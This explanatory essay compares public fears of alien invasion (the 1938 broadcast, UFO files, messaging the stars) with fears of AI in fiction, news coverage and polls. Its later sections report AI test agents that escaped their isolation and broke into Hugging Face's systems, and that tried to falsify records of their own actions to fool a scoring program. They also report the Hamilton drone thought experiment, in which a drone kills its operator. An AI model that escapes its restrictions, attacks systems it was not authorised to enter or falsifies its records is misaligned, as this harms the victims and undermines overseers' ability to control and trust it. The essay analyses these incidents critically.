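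The company did not expect to fool anyone, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Infamous “War of the Worlds” Radio Broadcast Was a Magnificent Fluke*. They thought the story was silly and were desperate to make it less dull, and their changes removed several clues that it was fiction. They cut references to the passing of time, so an invasion that took days in the first draft seemed to happen live. They also lengthened the bulletins, which pushed the station break past the usual half-hour mark. Someone who missed the opening had to wait almost 40 minutes to hear that this was a play. One actor studied a recording of a reporter watching the Hindenburg airship burn, and another played a cabinet minister in the voice of President Roosevelt.

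According to the US National Archives' Prologue Magazine, two large surveys found that 40 to 50 per cent of the audience tuned in late and missed the opening, including some who tuned in because a worried neighbour or relative had telephoned.

### How many people panicked?

The standard account of the 1938 *War of the Worlds* broadcast is *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) by Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton University. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) uses archives to reconstruct how the study came about. Frank Stanton, a researcher at CBS, wrote a questionnaire on the night of the broadcast, and interviewers began using it the next morning. In November the researcher Herta Herzog interviewed frightened listeners at length, and a Rockefeller fund gave the group $3,000 to continue. Cantril also relied on a national poll taken about six weeks after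 the broadcast.

He estimated that 6 million people heard the play, that 1.7 million of them took it for news and that 1.2 million were frightened, according to Time's *Radio*, a review of the book. So about 28 per cent of the audience believed the play, and about 70 per cent of the believers were frightened:

6,000,000 × 0.28 × 0.70 ≈ 1,200,000.

The interviews could not have produced these figures. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular myths, notes that 100 of the 135 people interviewed had come forward because the play frightened them. The historian A. Brad Schwartz also accuses Cantril of deliberately oversampling frightened people, according to a review of his book in The Daily Beast. Such a sample makes sense for studying why some people panic, but it can't be used to estimate how many people panicked.

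The national figures therefore depend on the poll, and Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow described problems with it in Slate (2013). Its estimate of the audience was more than twice as large as any other, and sensational newspaper stories about the panic may have influenced people's answers. Cantril admitted both points, but defended the poll because it reached homes without telephones. His count of the frightened is also too broad to measure panic. The media historian W. Joseph Campbell pointed out on his blog (Campbell, 2010) that it included people who were "frightened," "disturbed," or "excited," and a good thriller should have some such effect on anyone.

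A ratings company happened to telephone 5,000 households that evening to ask what they were listening to. About 2 per cent, or 100 households, named the play, Welles or something else that indicated CBS. None said they were listening to a news broadcast. If 28 per cent of the audience had believed the bulletins, as Cantril estimated, we would expect about 28 of these households to have said so. Some calls may have come before the bulletins became alarming, and a terrified listener might not have answered the telephone, but the absence of any such answers is still hard to reconcile with Cantril's estimate.

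There is even less evidence of injuries. Cantril's own researchers investigated a rumour that a Newark hospital had treated people for shock and found it was false. They also asked six New York City hospitals, and none had a record of anyone brought in because of the broadcast. No newspaper reported a verified suicide. Socolow adds in *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'* that the well-known photograph of a farmer waiting for the Martians with a gun was staged for Life magazine.

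Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, go much further and say that, on a generous reading, fewer than 50 Americans panicked enough to flee outside. This estimate is probably too low, since someone who ran outside for only a minute would have left no trace in an archive, but there is no evidence that a million people were in the streets.

Schwartz read almost 2,000 surviving letters about the broadcast, according to Reason's *Fake News and False Memories*. He expected stories of panic, but he told Princeton University (2018) that the vast majority of writers were alarmed by what the reported panic implied about their country, and that many doubted democracy could survive such convincing lies. People who write to a broadcaster are not a fair sample either, but a striking number of them were reacting to the newspapers.

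Schwartz also says that most of the people who were frightened thought the play was about a German attack or the end of the world foretold in the Bible, not aliens. The traffic jam at Grover's Mill may have been caused by people driving in to look for a meteorite, including two Princeton professors, rather than by people fleeing, as reporters said. The broadcast is therefore weak evidence about fear of extraterrestrials, even if we accept the larger estimates.

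Historians disagree about why the newspapers got the story so wrong. Pooley and Socolow blame the papers' rivalry with radio, which had taken much of their advertising during the Depression and given them a reason to make radio look irresponsible. Schwartz gives a kinder explanation in Smithsonian magazine, that anxious people telephoned the police, radio stations and newspaper offices, and journalists who heard the phones ringing concluded that the whole country was hysterical. Both explanations could be true. Most papers dropped the story within a day or two, which would be odd if they believed there had been a national catastrophe. The broadcasting regulator got the networks to agree informally not to use fictional news flashes again, and punished nobody.

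Cantril's book is better than its reputation as proof that radio controls people's minds. Its main finding, which came from Herzog, was that some frightened listeners soon calmed down after "checking up", by looking out of the window or trying another station, while others did not check or checked badly. This is more useful than the figure of 1.2 million to anyone worried about false alarms, because it suggests that people's ability to check a claim affects how long they believe it.

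### The riot in Quito

Broadcasts like the one in 1938 can be dangerous. On 12 February 1949, a station in Quito, Ecuador, broadcast its own version, with local place names and actors imitating public officials. Crowds ran into the streets. When the station admitted that it was a play, a mob threw stones at the building, which the station shared with the newspaper El Comercio, and set fire to it with staff inside. Accounts of the number of dead range from about six to twenty.

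Many people in Quito really were afraid. But the people in the building died because a crowd had just learned that there were no Martians and was angry at the deception, so the deaths don't measure how dangerous fear of aliens is by itself. Nobody surveyed the listeners, so we know even less about how many believed the play than we do for New Jersey.

### Officials prepare for hysteria

Americans began to report flying saucers in large numbers in the summer of 1947, and the Air Force opened an investigation called Project Sign. The Pentagon released the project's papers, among other files, in August 2026. *Pentagon Releases Fifth Tranche of Declassified UAP Files*, from the government technology news site MeriTalk, describes them. The investigators thought that witnesses had usually seen a real object that seemed strange because of the "limits of their personal experience". Many of the round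 objects were balloons, and a few other sightings were probably Venus. A small number of sightings had no reasonable everyday explanation. The investigators considered whether these were "vehicles from another planet" and found no evidence that they were.

This was a sensible way to treat a speculative threat, because the investigators checked the reports without assuming that unexplained sightings were alien. But some cases always remained unexplained. In a March 1952 talk, Captain Edward Ruppelt of the Air Force said that about 20 per cent of some 800 cases were still unexplained, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Releases New Batch of Declassified UAP Files*.

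In January 1953 the CIA asked a panel of scientists under the physicist Howard Robertson to review the best UFO cases. The panel found no sign of a direct threat from the objects, but it worried that a flood of reports could clog the channels the military needed to warn of a Soviet attack, and that an enemy might exploit public hysteria. It recommended an education campaign to "debunk" flying saucers. Its minutes suggest that psychologists should advise on the campaign, and they name Cantril, the author of *The Invasion from Mars*.

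So the panel had treated a doubtful estimate of one panic as a credential for planning against another. Its worry about clogged telephone lines was reasonable, since lines did jam in New York in 1938, and events in Quito had shown that worse was possible. But the government kept the panel's full report secret for years. When it came out, people who suspected a cover-up had a real document in which officials discussed how to change the public's mind.

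### Should anyone send messages to the stars?

Scientists' main argument about alien danger has been over messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), which means deliberately sending signals to possible civilizations elsewhere. On 16 November 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a message of 1,679 binary digits towards a star cluster called M13. Since 1,679 is the product of the primes 23 and 73, a recipient might think to arrange the digits in a rectangle, where they form simple pictures of a human figure, DNA and the solar system. M13 is about 25,000 light years away, so an answer would take at least 50,000 years. This message prompted Martin Ryle's protest. Later senders chose much closer stars. In 2017 METI International, which promotes such messages, helped send one to a star 12 light years away, so an answer could arrive in the 2040s.

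In 2010 Hawking warned that a visit from aliens might turn out as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. He objected to drawing aliens' attention but not to looking for them, and in 2015 he helped launch Breakthrough Listen, a large project to search for their signals. The Columbus analogy shows that contact with a stronger society can be disastrous, but both societies were human, and Columbus had come for gold, land and converts a few weeks' sail from home. Aliens would have to travel much farther and might have other motives.

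In February 2015 more than twenty scientists, writers and businesspeople, including Elon Musk and the science fiction writer David Brin, signed a statement against sending messages to aliens without a worldwide discussion first. They said that nobody can know how aliens would respond, and that a few people with a powerful transmitter should not decide for everyone. They did not claim that an attack was likely, and a person who thinks the chance of harm is tiny could still agree with them.

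METI's defenders reply that it is too late to hide. Earth has leaked radio and television signals for about a century, and oxygen in its atmosphere has been a visible sign of life for more than two billion years. Douglas Vakoch, founder of METI International, argues that any civilization able to cross interstellar space to attack us could already detect us. Defenders also point out that if every civilization listens and none transmits, nobody will hear anything.

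Critics answer that ordinary broadcasts become too faint to detect after a fairly short distance, at least with instruments like ours, whereas a focused beam can be detected much further away. Some astronomical radars are as powerful, but they do not usually aim at one star repeatedly. The defence also weakens the case for sending a message, because if aliens already know about us, a message adds little danger but also tells them little about our existence. Vakoch replies that they may know we are here and still be waiting for a sign that we want to talk. This is possible, but then a message could change their behaviour, which is what the critics fear.

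In a 2011 study, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman described a wide range of harmful outcomes of contact with aliens, but also good ones, from the knowledge gained by merely detecting a signal to help with hunger and disease. They did not recommend permanent silence. They advised senders to begin with mathematics and leave out human biology until they knew who they were dealing with, since a hostile civilization could use biological information to design a weapon. In one scenario, aliens noticed the greenhouse gases in our atmosphere and decided that we were dangerous. Several newspapers reported this as a NASA warning that aliens might attack over global warming. Domagal-Goldman worked at NASA but had written the paper in his own time, and he had to explain publicly that it was not the agency's work.

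Nearly all of this happened without public alarm. No country has passed a ban in response to the statement. Astronomers have agreed on principles for consulting before answering a signal, but these are voluntary and do not stop anyone from sending the first one. There is little sign here that fear of hostile aliens distorts policy. Governments may have neglected a reasonable question about who has the right to transmit because it sounds like science fiction, or they may have judged other matters more urgent.

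### A comet with unusual features

On 1 July 2025 astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third known object from outside the solar system to pass through it. Later that month the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb and two colleagues asked in a paper whether it might be alien technology, possibly hostile. They presented the paper largely as an exercise and said the object was most likely a comet. In later interviews and essays Loeb gave much higher odds that it was artificial.

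One of his arguments was that the object travelled within 5 degrees of the plane in which Earth orbits the Sun, though in the opposite direction. If natural objects arrive from random directions, the probability of an alignment that close is

(1 − cos 5°) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.002,

or one in 500. This is correct, but it is not the probability that the object is natural. To get that, we also need to know how likely an alien craft was in the first place. Suppose that one interstellar object in a million is a craft, and that every craft would arrive in this plane. The alignment then makes a craft 500 times likelier relative to a comet, which raises the odds to only about one in 2,000. The one in a million is invented, but any honest calculation needs some such number. Loeb also picked out the alignment after seeing the orbit, and almost any object has some unlikely feature if one looks for long enough.

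NASA answered at a press conference on 19 November 2025. Its officials said the object looked and behaved like a comet, and showed pictures from several spacecraft. Telescopes had found a cloud of gas and dust around it, rich in carbon dioxide. It came no closer to Earth than about 270 million kilometres, nearly twice the distance to the Sun, so it was no threat whatever it was made of. Pictures taken from Mars orbit in early October had gone unreleased for more than a month because of a government shutdown, and some people took the delay as a sign that NASA was hiding something. The visible response consisted mostly of online speculation and requests for the pictures, though headlines alone are not enough to rule out panic.

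### Secrecy and the files of 2026

The suspicion had some basis in earlier government secrecy. In July 1947 the Army airfield at Roswell, New Mexico, announced that it had recovered a flying disc, then said it was a weather balloon. In 1994 the Air Force said that the wreckage probably came from Project Mogul, a secret programme that used balloons to listen for Soviet nuclear tests. People who doubted the weather balloon story had correctly suspected that the government was hiding something, but they were mistaken about what. Pilots and others also reported secret spy planes as UFOs, and officials could not say publicly what they were.

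In March 2024 the Pentagon's office for UAP (unidentified anomalous phenomena, the official term for UFOs) published a history of American investigations since 1945. The office found no evidence that any investigation had confirmed alien technology. Most sightings were ordinary objects, and there was too little data to explain many of the rest. The office traced claims about captured alien craft partly to a small group of people who repeated the story to one another, and partly to witnesses who misunderstood real secret programmes they had come across. A supposed piece of alien metal turned out to be an alloy made on Earth.

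The office could not easily settle the matter because it belongs to the department that people suspect. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that in the 1980s an Air Force colonel had given fake photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, a secret base in Nevada, to distract attention from stealth aircraft. According to the newspaper, the Pentagon had learned this from the colonel but left it out of the published history.

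In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to release their files on UFOs. The Pentagon published the first batch on 8 May, including some records from the late 1940s (ABC News, *Pentagon releases declassified UFO files from various federal agencies*, 2026). *US releases new batch of declassified UFO files* (Turan, 2026) and *Pentagon, UFO'lar hakkında yeni belgeler paylaştı* (Sözcü, 2026) give the dates of the second through sixth batches. The seventh came on 23 October, according to *Pentagon releases 7th batch of UFO files* (Anews, 2026).

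| Release in 2026 | New files | Among the contents |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May, 22 May and 12 June | 294 in all | Records from several agencies |
| 10 July | 40 | Guards chasing an object near a Texas nuclear weapons plant in 2015 |
| 7 August | 41 | Papers from Project Sign |
| 18 September | 72 | Ruppelt's talk of 1952 and police reports from Colorado |
| 23 October | 28 documents, plus videos and images | An investigation of creatures reported at a Utah ranch |

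Hindustan Times' *Inside Pentagon's latest UFO file* describes the July files, which include records of a 1949 conference at Los Alamos where leading physicists discussed "green fireballs" seen over the nuclear laboratory. MeriTalk's *DOD Releases Seventh Batch of Declassified UAP Files* covers the October papers. In 2010 a contractor on a military research programme had visited the ranch and recorded hair samples and witnesses' drawings of the creatures. The programme was meant to study possible aerospace threats more than 40 years ahead, and Sözcü puts its 2008 funding at about 22 million dollars. This is a clear case of an institution spending money on poorly supported claims, although the sum is tiny compared with the American defence budget.

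None of the files confirms alien life. The Pentagon describes them as cases that remain unresolved, often because there is too little data to identify the object. A collection of only unresolved cases makes sightings seem stranger than they usually are, because it omits those that turned out to be balloons or Venus. When the Air Force closed its main investigation in 1969, it had left 701 of 12,618 sightings unidentified, or about one in eighteen.

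Releasing the files has not ended the suspicion so far. In early June, after the first two releases, eight in ten Americans told CBS News that the government knew more about UFOs than it was telling, and three in ten said the material had made them more likely to believe that aliens had visited. Secrecy probably helps to sustain such beliefs, because it lets people assume that missing evidence has been hidden. It cannot be the only cause, since suspicion of the government and belief in alien craft do not always rise together. Kovac (2026), in *More Americans believe the government is withholding information about UFOs*, reports that suspicion was higher than in 1996, while belief in alien craft had fallen since 2021. The Pentagon says it will release more files, so people disappointed by one batch can still expect proof in the next.

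## AI in fiction and news, and the incidents behind the headlines

Arguments about flying saucers tend to stall for lack of evidence, because nobody has an alien to examine. AI systems exist, however, and some have broken into computers that nobody told them to access. We can therefore look at how novels, films and newspapers have portrayed AI, and then compare reports of a few famous incidents with what the systems did.

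### Hopes and fears in fiction

People have imagined intelligent machines since at least Homer's *Iliad*, according to the Royal Society's findings from four workshops on such stories. In 2019, researchers examined 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. The films in the last column of this table are only examples.

| Hope | Matching fear | A familiar example |
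|---|---|---|
| A much longer life | Losing one's identity | *Transcendence*: a dying scientist copies his mind into a computer, and his friends doubt that the result is him. |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant | *WALL·E*: machines look after people who can no longer look after themselves. |
| Having one's desires fulfilled | People no longer needing each other | *Her*: a lonely man falls in love with his operating system. |
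| Power over others | The machines turning on their owners | *The Terminator*: a military computer attacks the people who built it. |

Hostile AI is only one of the four fears, though the categories don't show how common each one is. If fiction has taught people to fear AI, we should expect it to have also taught them to hope for too much from it, since the same film can do both.

Loss of control turns each hope into its matching fear. An army that wants a machine strong enough to defeat its enemies has to worry about what happens if the machine stops obeying. Researchers who study misalignment have a fairly similar worry, except that films usually also give the machine hatred or a longing for freedom. The overlap doesn't show that the researchers got the idea from films. The 300 works include non-fiction, so novelists and forecasters may have borrowed from each other or noticed the same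 problem independently.

According to the survey, these hopes and fears can influence how people develop, use and regulate AI, even when they have little to do with the real technology. This is plausible, but it needs evidence about developers and regulators, which a catalogue of stories doesn't provide.

### The stories that experts complain about

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics from fields including computing, literature and education. They asked which stories about AI were most common, who told them, how far they differed from reality and which stories were missing. They then coded the transcripts, tagging passages by theme.

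The academics described two kinds of positive story. In one, AI solves all the world's problems, and in the other it works by something like magic. They also described two kinds of negative story. In those that Chubb and her colleagues call "existentially spectacular", a superintelligent machine takes over. In those they call "individually threatening", AI takes people's jobs or puts them in danger. Everyone interviewed thought that swinging between such extremes was unhelpful. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses, such as housework and care for the elderly, and about who gains and who loses from the technology.

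Chubb and colleagues conclude from interviews with academics that the dominant stories distract and mislead the public. They acknowledge that they didn't interview the public or study the stories themselves, so the interviews can't establish this. The academics also took it as given that dominant stories exist, partly because the questions were worded that way. But the interviews took place in the summer of 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and nearly three before the *Statement on AI Risk*, so they do show that the complaint didn't begin as a reaction to either.

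### What the newspapers printed

Media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, according to *A Semi-Automated Narrative Analysis Through Frame Semantics* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). The study analysed more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 articles published in the six months before and the six months after the launch. After the launch, articles also linked AI more closely with danger and gave more space to experts and political leaders.

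Roe and Perkins (2023), in *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT*, collected 671 British headlines about AI from the first five months of 2023. They grouped headlines that seemed to share a meaning, without setting categories in advance, and refined the groups as they went.

The largest group was "impending danger", with 248 headlines (37 per cent). Another 173 (26 per cent) explained a product or reported an update, 89 (13 per cent) described benefits, and 77 (11 per cent) described errors or harmful uses. The rest were mostly jokes, experiments by journalists and headlines that fitted no group.

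The 37 per cent covers much more than headlines about killer machines. Of the three examples Roe and Perkins give, only the one reporting Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation" is clearly about the end of humanity. Another reports a warning that AI will put a quarter of jobs at risk, and the third reports that the head of OpenAI told American senators AI could do "significant harm".

Roe and Perkins also call the coverage sensationalised, and some of it surely was, but a frightening headline can be accurate. The head of OpenAI did ask the Senate for regulation, and a newspaper that left out his warning would have misled its readers. We have to compare a headline with the event it reports before we can call it inflated. Roe and Perkins's sample ends on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so it misses most of the coverage of that warning.

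### A larger sample from six countries

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines which AI harms the news describes. The researchers gathered English-language articles about AI that outlets in six countries published online between January 2022 and October 2024. Many pages had vanished or were behind paywalls, leaving 31,252 articles that they could read in full.

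There were too many articles to code by hand, so the researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model picked out articles that described an effect of AI, summarised the harmful effects and put each one into one of seven categories. The researchers tested it on 300 effects they had labelled themselves, and it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means perfect labelling. They ended up with 36,793 harmful effects from 12,385 articles. By this count, only about 40 per cent of the articles mentioned any harm.

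The next table gives the percentage of these 12,385 articles that mentioned each of four kinds of harm, by country. An article could mention more than one.

| | Economic, social or environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |
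| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |

Articles about an AI escaping human control fall into a separate category, which covers the failures and limitations of AI systems. This category was largest in Israel, at 21.4 per cent, and in the United States, at 20.0 per cent. It also includes articles about unreliable chatbots, so stories about machines turning on humanity must have been a fairly small part of these outlets' coverage of AI's harms. Regular readers would have seen stories about fraud, deepfakes and lost jobs much more often.

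Articles counted under the same risk could be about very different things. Right-leaning American outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36.1 per cent of their articles, compared with 24.9 per cent for left-leaning ones. But the right-leaning outlets often meant bias against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones wrote about algorithms that refused mortgages to applicants of colour. On failures of AI systems, some right-leaning outlets warned that AI might wipe out humanity, while left-leaning ones wrote about safeguards that are easy to break. Allaham and colleagues gave these as examples and did not count them. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from the outlets furthest to the right.

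British newspapers seem less divided. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen and his colleagues found that right-leaning papers wrote more about the economy and national security, and left-leaning ones more about discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins looked for the same split five years later and found few significant differences between the two groups. They studied fewer articles than Brennen's team and read only the headlines, so they could have missed it.

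Some themes don't fit into a list of harms. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, between 2020 and 2023. The researchers found that the reports often treated AI's impact as unavoidable and its direction as uncertain. Believing this could affect readers' judgement of what anyone can do about a risk, even if they never read about killer robots.

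### Why counting themes is not enough

None of these content studies can show how the coverage affected readers, or whether people treat films as history, as Yudkowsky complained they do. A count gives a headline that millions saw the same weight as one that hardly anyone noticed.

If newspaper warnings about AI double in the same months that public worry rises, those figures alone don't show the cause. The articles may have frightened people, or people who were already worried may have clicked on more such articles, leading editors to commission more of them. Or both may have risen because of a real event, such as the release of a chatbot that did things most people thought computers couldn't do.

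Roe and Perkins rely partly on agenda-setting theory, which the communication researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw proposed in 1972. According to this theory, heavy coverage of an issue makes people think it is important. The theory is about how people rank issues, so it could be true even if coverage has no effect on how likely people think a disaster is. Roe and Perkins suggest comparing headlines with opinion polls as a next step. This would help, but it could not separate the three explanations, since all of them predict that coverage and worry will rise together.

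Few researchers have tested whether news stories change people's minds about AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60 per cent used surveys, 12.4 per cent used survey experiments like Hoes and Gilardi's, and only 3.2 per cent analysed news media. Survey experiments can test whether an article changes readers' minds, but most of these were probably about other things. Biały and colleagues were surprised that hardly any of the studies dealt with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what a human mind can), which is the subject of most of the catastrophe stories.

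### Three stories that grew in the telling

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published an experiment in which two chatbots bargained over books, hats and balls. The researchers trained the bots on negotiations between people, then let them practise against each other. The bots were rewarded for good deals but not for proper English, so they drifted into repetitions such as "to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to keep the bots using English.

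By the end of July, newspapers and websites were reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented its own language, and some said that the engineers had panicked. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage irresponsible. He pointed out that researchers change the settings of experiments all the time, which is not the same as shutting down an AI. Several outlets published corrections within days, but the story kept circulating on social media, and USA Today was still correcting it in 2021.

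The story about the drone began with a mistake by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force. In May 2023 he spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes told it not to attack, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the tower that the operator used to communicate with it.

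The summary spread around the world in early June, just after the Center for AI Safety's statement. The Air Force said it had run no such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. He added that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The society added the correction to its summary, and many outlets reported the denial within a day or so. This correction spread much more widely than Facebook's, perhaps because a colonel retracting a story about a killer drone is also newsworthy.

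As a thought experiment, the drone illustrates Omohundro's argument reasonably well. It removes whatever stops it from earning points, and it doesn't need to hate anyone to do so. But a thought experiment only shows what follows from its assumptions. A simulation would have been much stronger evidence, because it would have shown a real program behaving this way under some conditions. People who repeated the story as a test result were claiming evidence that didn't exist.

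Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. People were only supposed to watch. Within days the site had, by its own count, more than a million agents, and people were sharing screenshots in which agents founded a religion, complained about their owners and discussed a private language. Some well-known technologists thought they were seeing the first machine society.

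There was no reliable way to tell whether a machine had written a post on the site. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents, and that people could post while posing as agents. Many agents wrote their own posts, but their owners could tell them what to write about, and the models behind them had learned from human writing, including a great deal of science fiction. An agent that writes about overthrowing humanity may therefore just be continuing a familiar story. Sceptical articles appeared within about a week. Wiz also found that the site exposed private messages and access keys to strangers, a real danger but a less exciting story than the agents' religion.

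All three cases involve a similar error. Each contained something true, either that programs can drift away from what their makers wanted or that careless people can connect agents to the internet without proper security. The reports, or the people sharing them, added the claim that a machine had secret plans of its own. A reader who later learned the truth might have concluded that any report of AI agents conspiring was nonsense. Since all three cases are famous for being mistakes, we can't use them to estimate how often reporters get AI wrong.

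### The break-in at Hugging Face

About five months after Moltbook opened, AI agents really did organise themselves on a message board and attack a company.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It used weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models were capable of. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but some of them got round both restrictions. On 11 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

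According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had stopped an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said that the models were its own. This was the reverse of the Moltbook story, since the machine's owner confirmed the victim's report of an attack by a machine.

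The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

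The incident caused limited harm. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained some private data and passwords from Hugging Face and took control of part of OpenAI's research systems, but did not affect OpenAI's products or customer data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

The company had missed earlier warnings. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and had also seen agents reach the internet when they weren't supposed to. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is mainly about this failure. Accident investigators find this kind of ordinary human failure in many industries, but it is too undramatic to be the subject of a film.

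### What the agents were trying to do

Early reports, including those in The Decoder in July and Fortune (2026), said that the agents broke in because they wanted to steal the answers to their test. Fortune added that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Both outlets relied on what the companies had said so far, and the August reports showed that both descriptions needed correcting.

The test asked each agent to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Many agents on the message board found a shortcut to the right answer without doing the task, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it and fail them for cheating. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers.

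OpenAI instead emphasizes looking up solutions online, which it lists as "a primary driver" of the incident. But the two accounts are closer than they sound. OpenAI also says that many agents kept going days after they had the right answer because of what they believed about the scoring. They were wrong, since OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

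The claim that the agents didn't know what they were doing is also wrong. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined in because they thought it would help the group. OpenAI quotes one agent's reasoning about the attack: "This is arguably unauthorized." Fortune had better grounds for reporting the impression of Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An agent can know that it is breaking the rules without wanting to do damage. These corrections made the story more alarming, unlike those in 2017 and 2023, which made the stories less alarming.

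Words like "believed" and "recognised" refer here to the reasoning that the models write out while they work. Nobody had such direct evidence about the Martians or the saucers, but the written reasoning may leave out part of what produces the behaviour. METR's researchers had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 extremely long records of agents at work, so they had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, although METR says any important removals are marked in the text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

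### How far the films fit

Parts of the incident would suit a film. Hundreds of AI agents ignored the limits people had set, divided up the work and attacked a company together. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in small ways.

The agents' motives, however, were unlike those of hostile AIs in fiction. In every case METR saw, the agents wanted to falsify the records to fool the automatic scoring program, and their reasoning did not mention fooling people. They wanted to pass a test, and showed no hatred of humans or interest in ruling them. Unlike the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, they did not fight to keep running. Some took part in risky experiments to gain information for the others, and ended up crashing or cutting short their own runs. This is consistent with Omohundro's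 argument, under which an agent has a reason to keep running only as long as doing so serves its goal, since an agent that expected to fail anyway had little to lose by ending its run.

In the days before the attack, the agents used the message board mostly to tell one another how to cheat on a test. Somebody who had learned about AI from *The Terminator* would have looked there for hatred of humans, but the more useful warning signs were agents that refused to give up on an impossible task or took an unusual interest in how they were being scored. OpenAI says it will now use much more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning and will isolate them more strictly during tests.

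The incident was one of many. By the end of July Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder, and METR had documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. These vary widely in seriousness, and most did not involve an attack on another organisation. They come largely from tests, where companies deliberately give models difficult tasks and sometimes remove safeguards, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user's assistant will misbehave.

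Harm from AI agents acting against their developers' wishes is therefore no longer confined to stories. Extinction remains a speculative threat. The July break-in was serious, but Hugging Face shut the agents out within days and OpenAI stopped the runs about a week later. To cause a catastrophe, a system would also have to be able to do harm on a vastly larger scale and keep people from stopping it, and none of the incidents involved anything of that kind. The break-in does support one step in the argument for taking the danger seriously, because critics can no longer reply that a machine that knowingly breaks the rules to reach its goal is only a thought experiment, as Hamilton's drone was.

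## What polls say people fear

In an April 2023 survey by the polling company YouGov, 46 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and 25 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would. In later polls, the share of Americans who fear AI has ranged from a third to nearly three-quarters, largely because the polls asked different questions.

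### Nine ways for humanity to end

YouGov questioned 1,000 adult citizens online between 7 and 11 April 2023. It gave them nine possible causes of human extinction, some taken from an earlier survey that let people suggest their own.

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned (%) |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66 |
| World war | 66 |
| Pandemic | 53 |
| Climate change | 52 |
| Artificial intelligence | 46 |
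| Act of God | 42 |
| Asteroid impact | 37 |
| Global inability to have children | 31 |
| Alien invasion | 25 |

The four dangers ranked above AI had all killed people already. The availability heuristic would predict this order, but so would a sensible reading of the evidence. Alien invasion came last, below worldwide infertility, although few disasters are more familiar from films. This suggests that familiarity alone is not enough to frighten people.

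In the poll, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. This is the opposite of what Slovic's work on risk perception suggests, which is that people should fear AI less once they know it better. Age may explain part of the difference. Adults under 30, who probably use AI more, were twice as likely to be concerned as people over 64. The age gap was about as large for alien invasion, which nobody has experienced.

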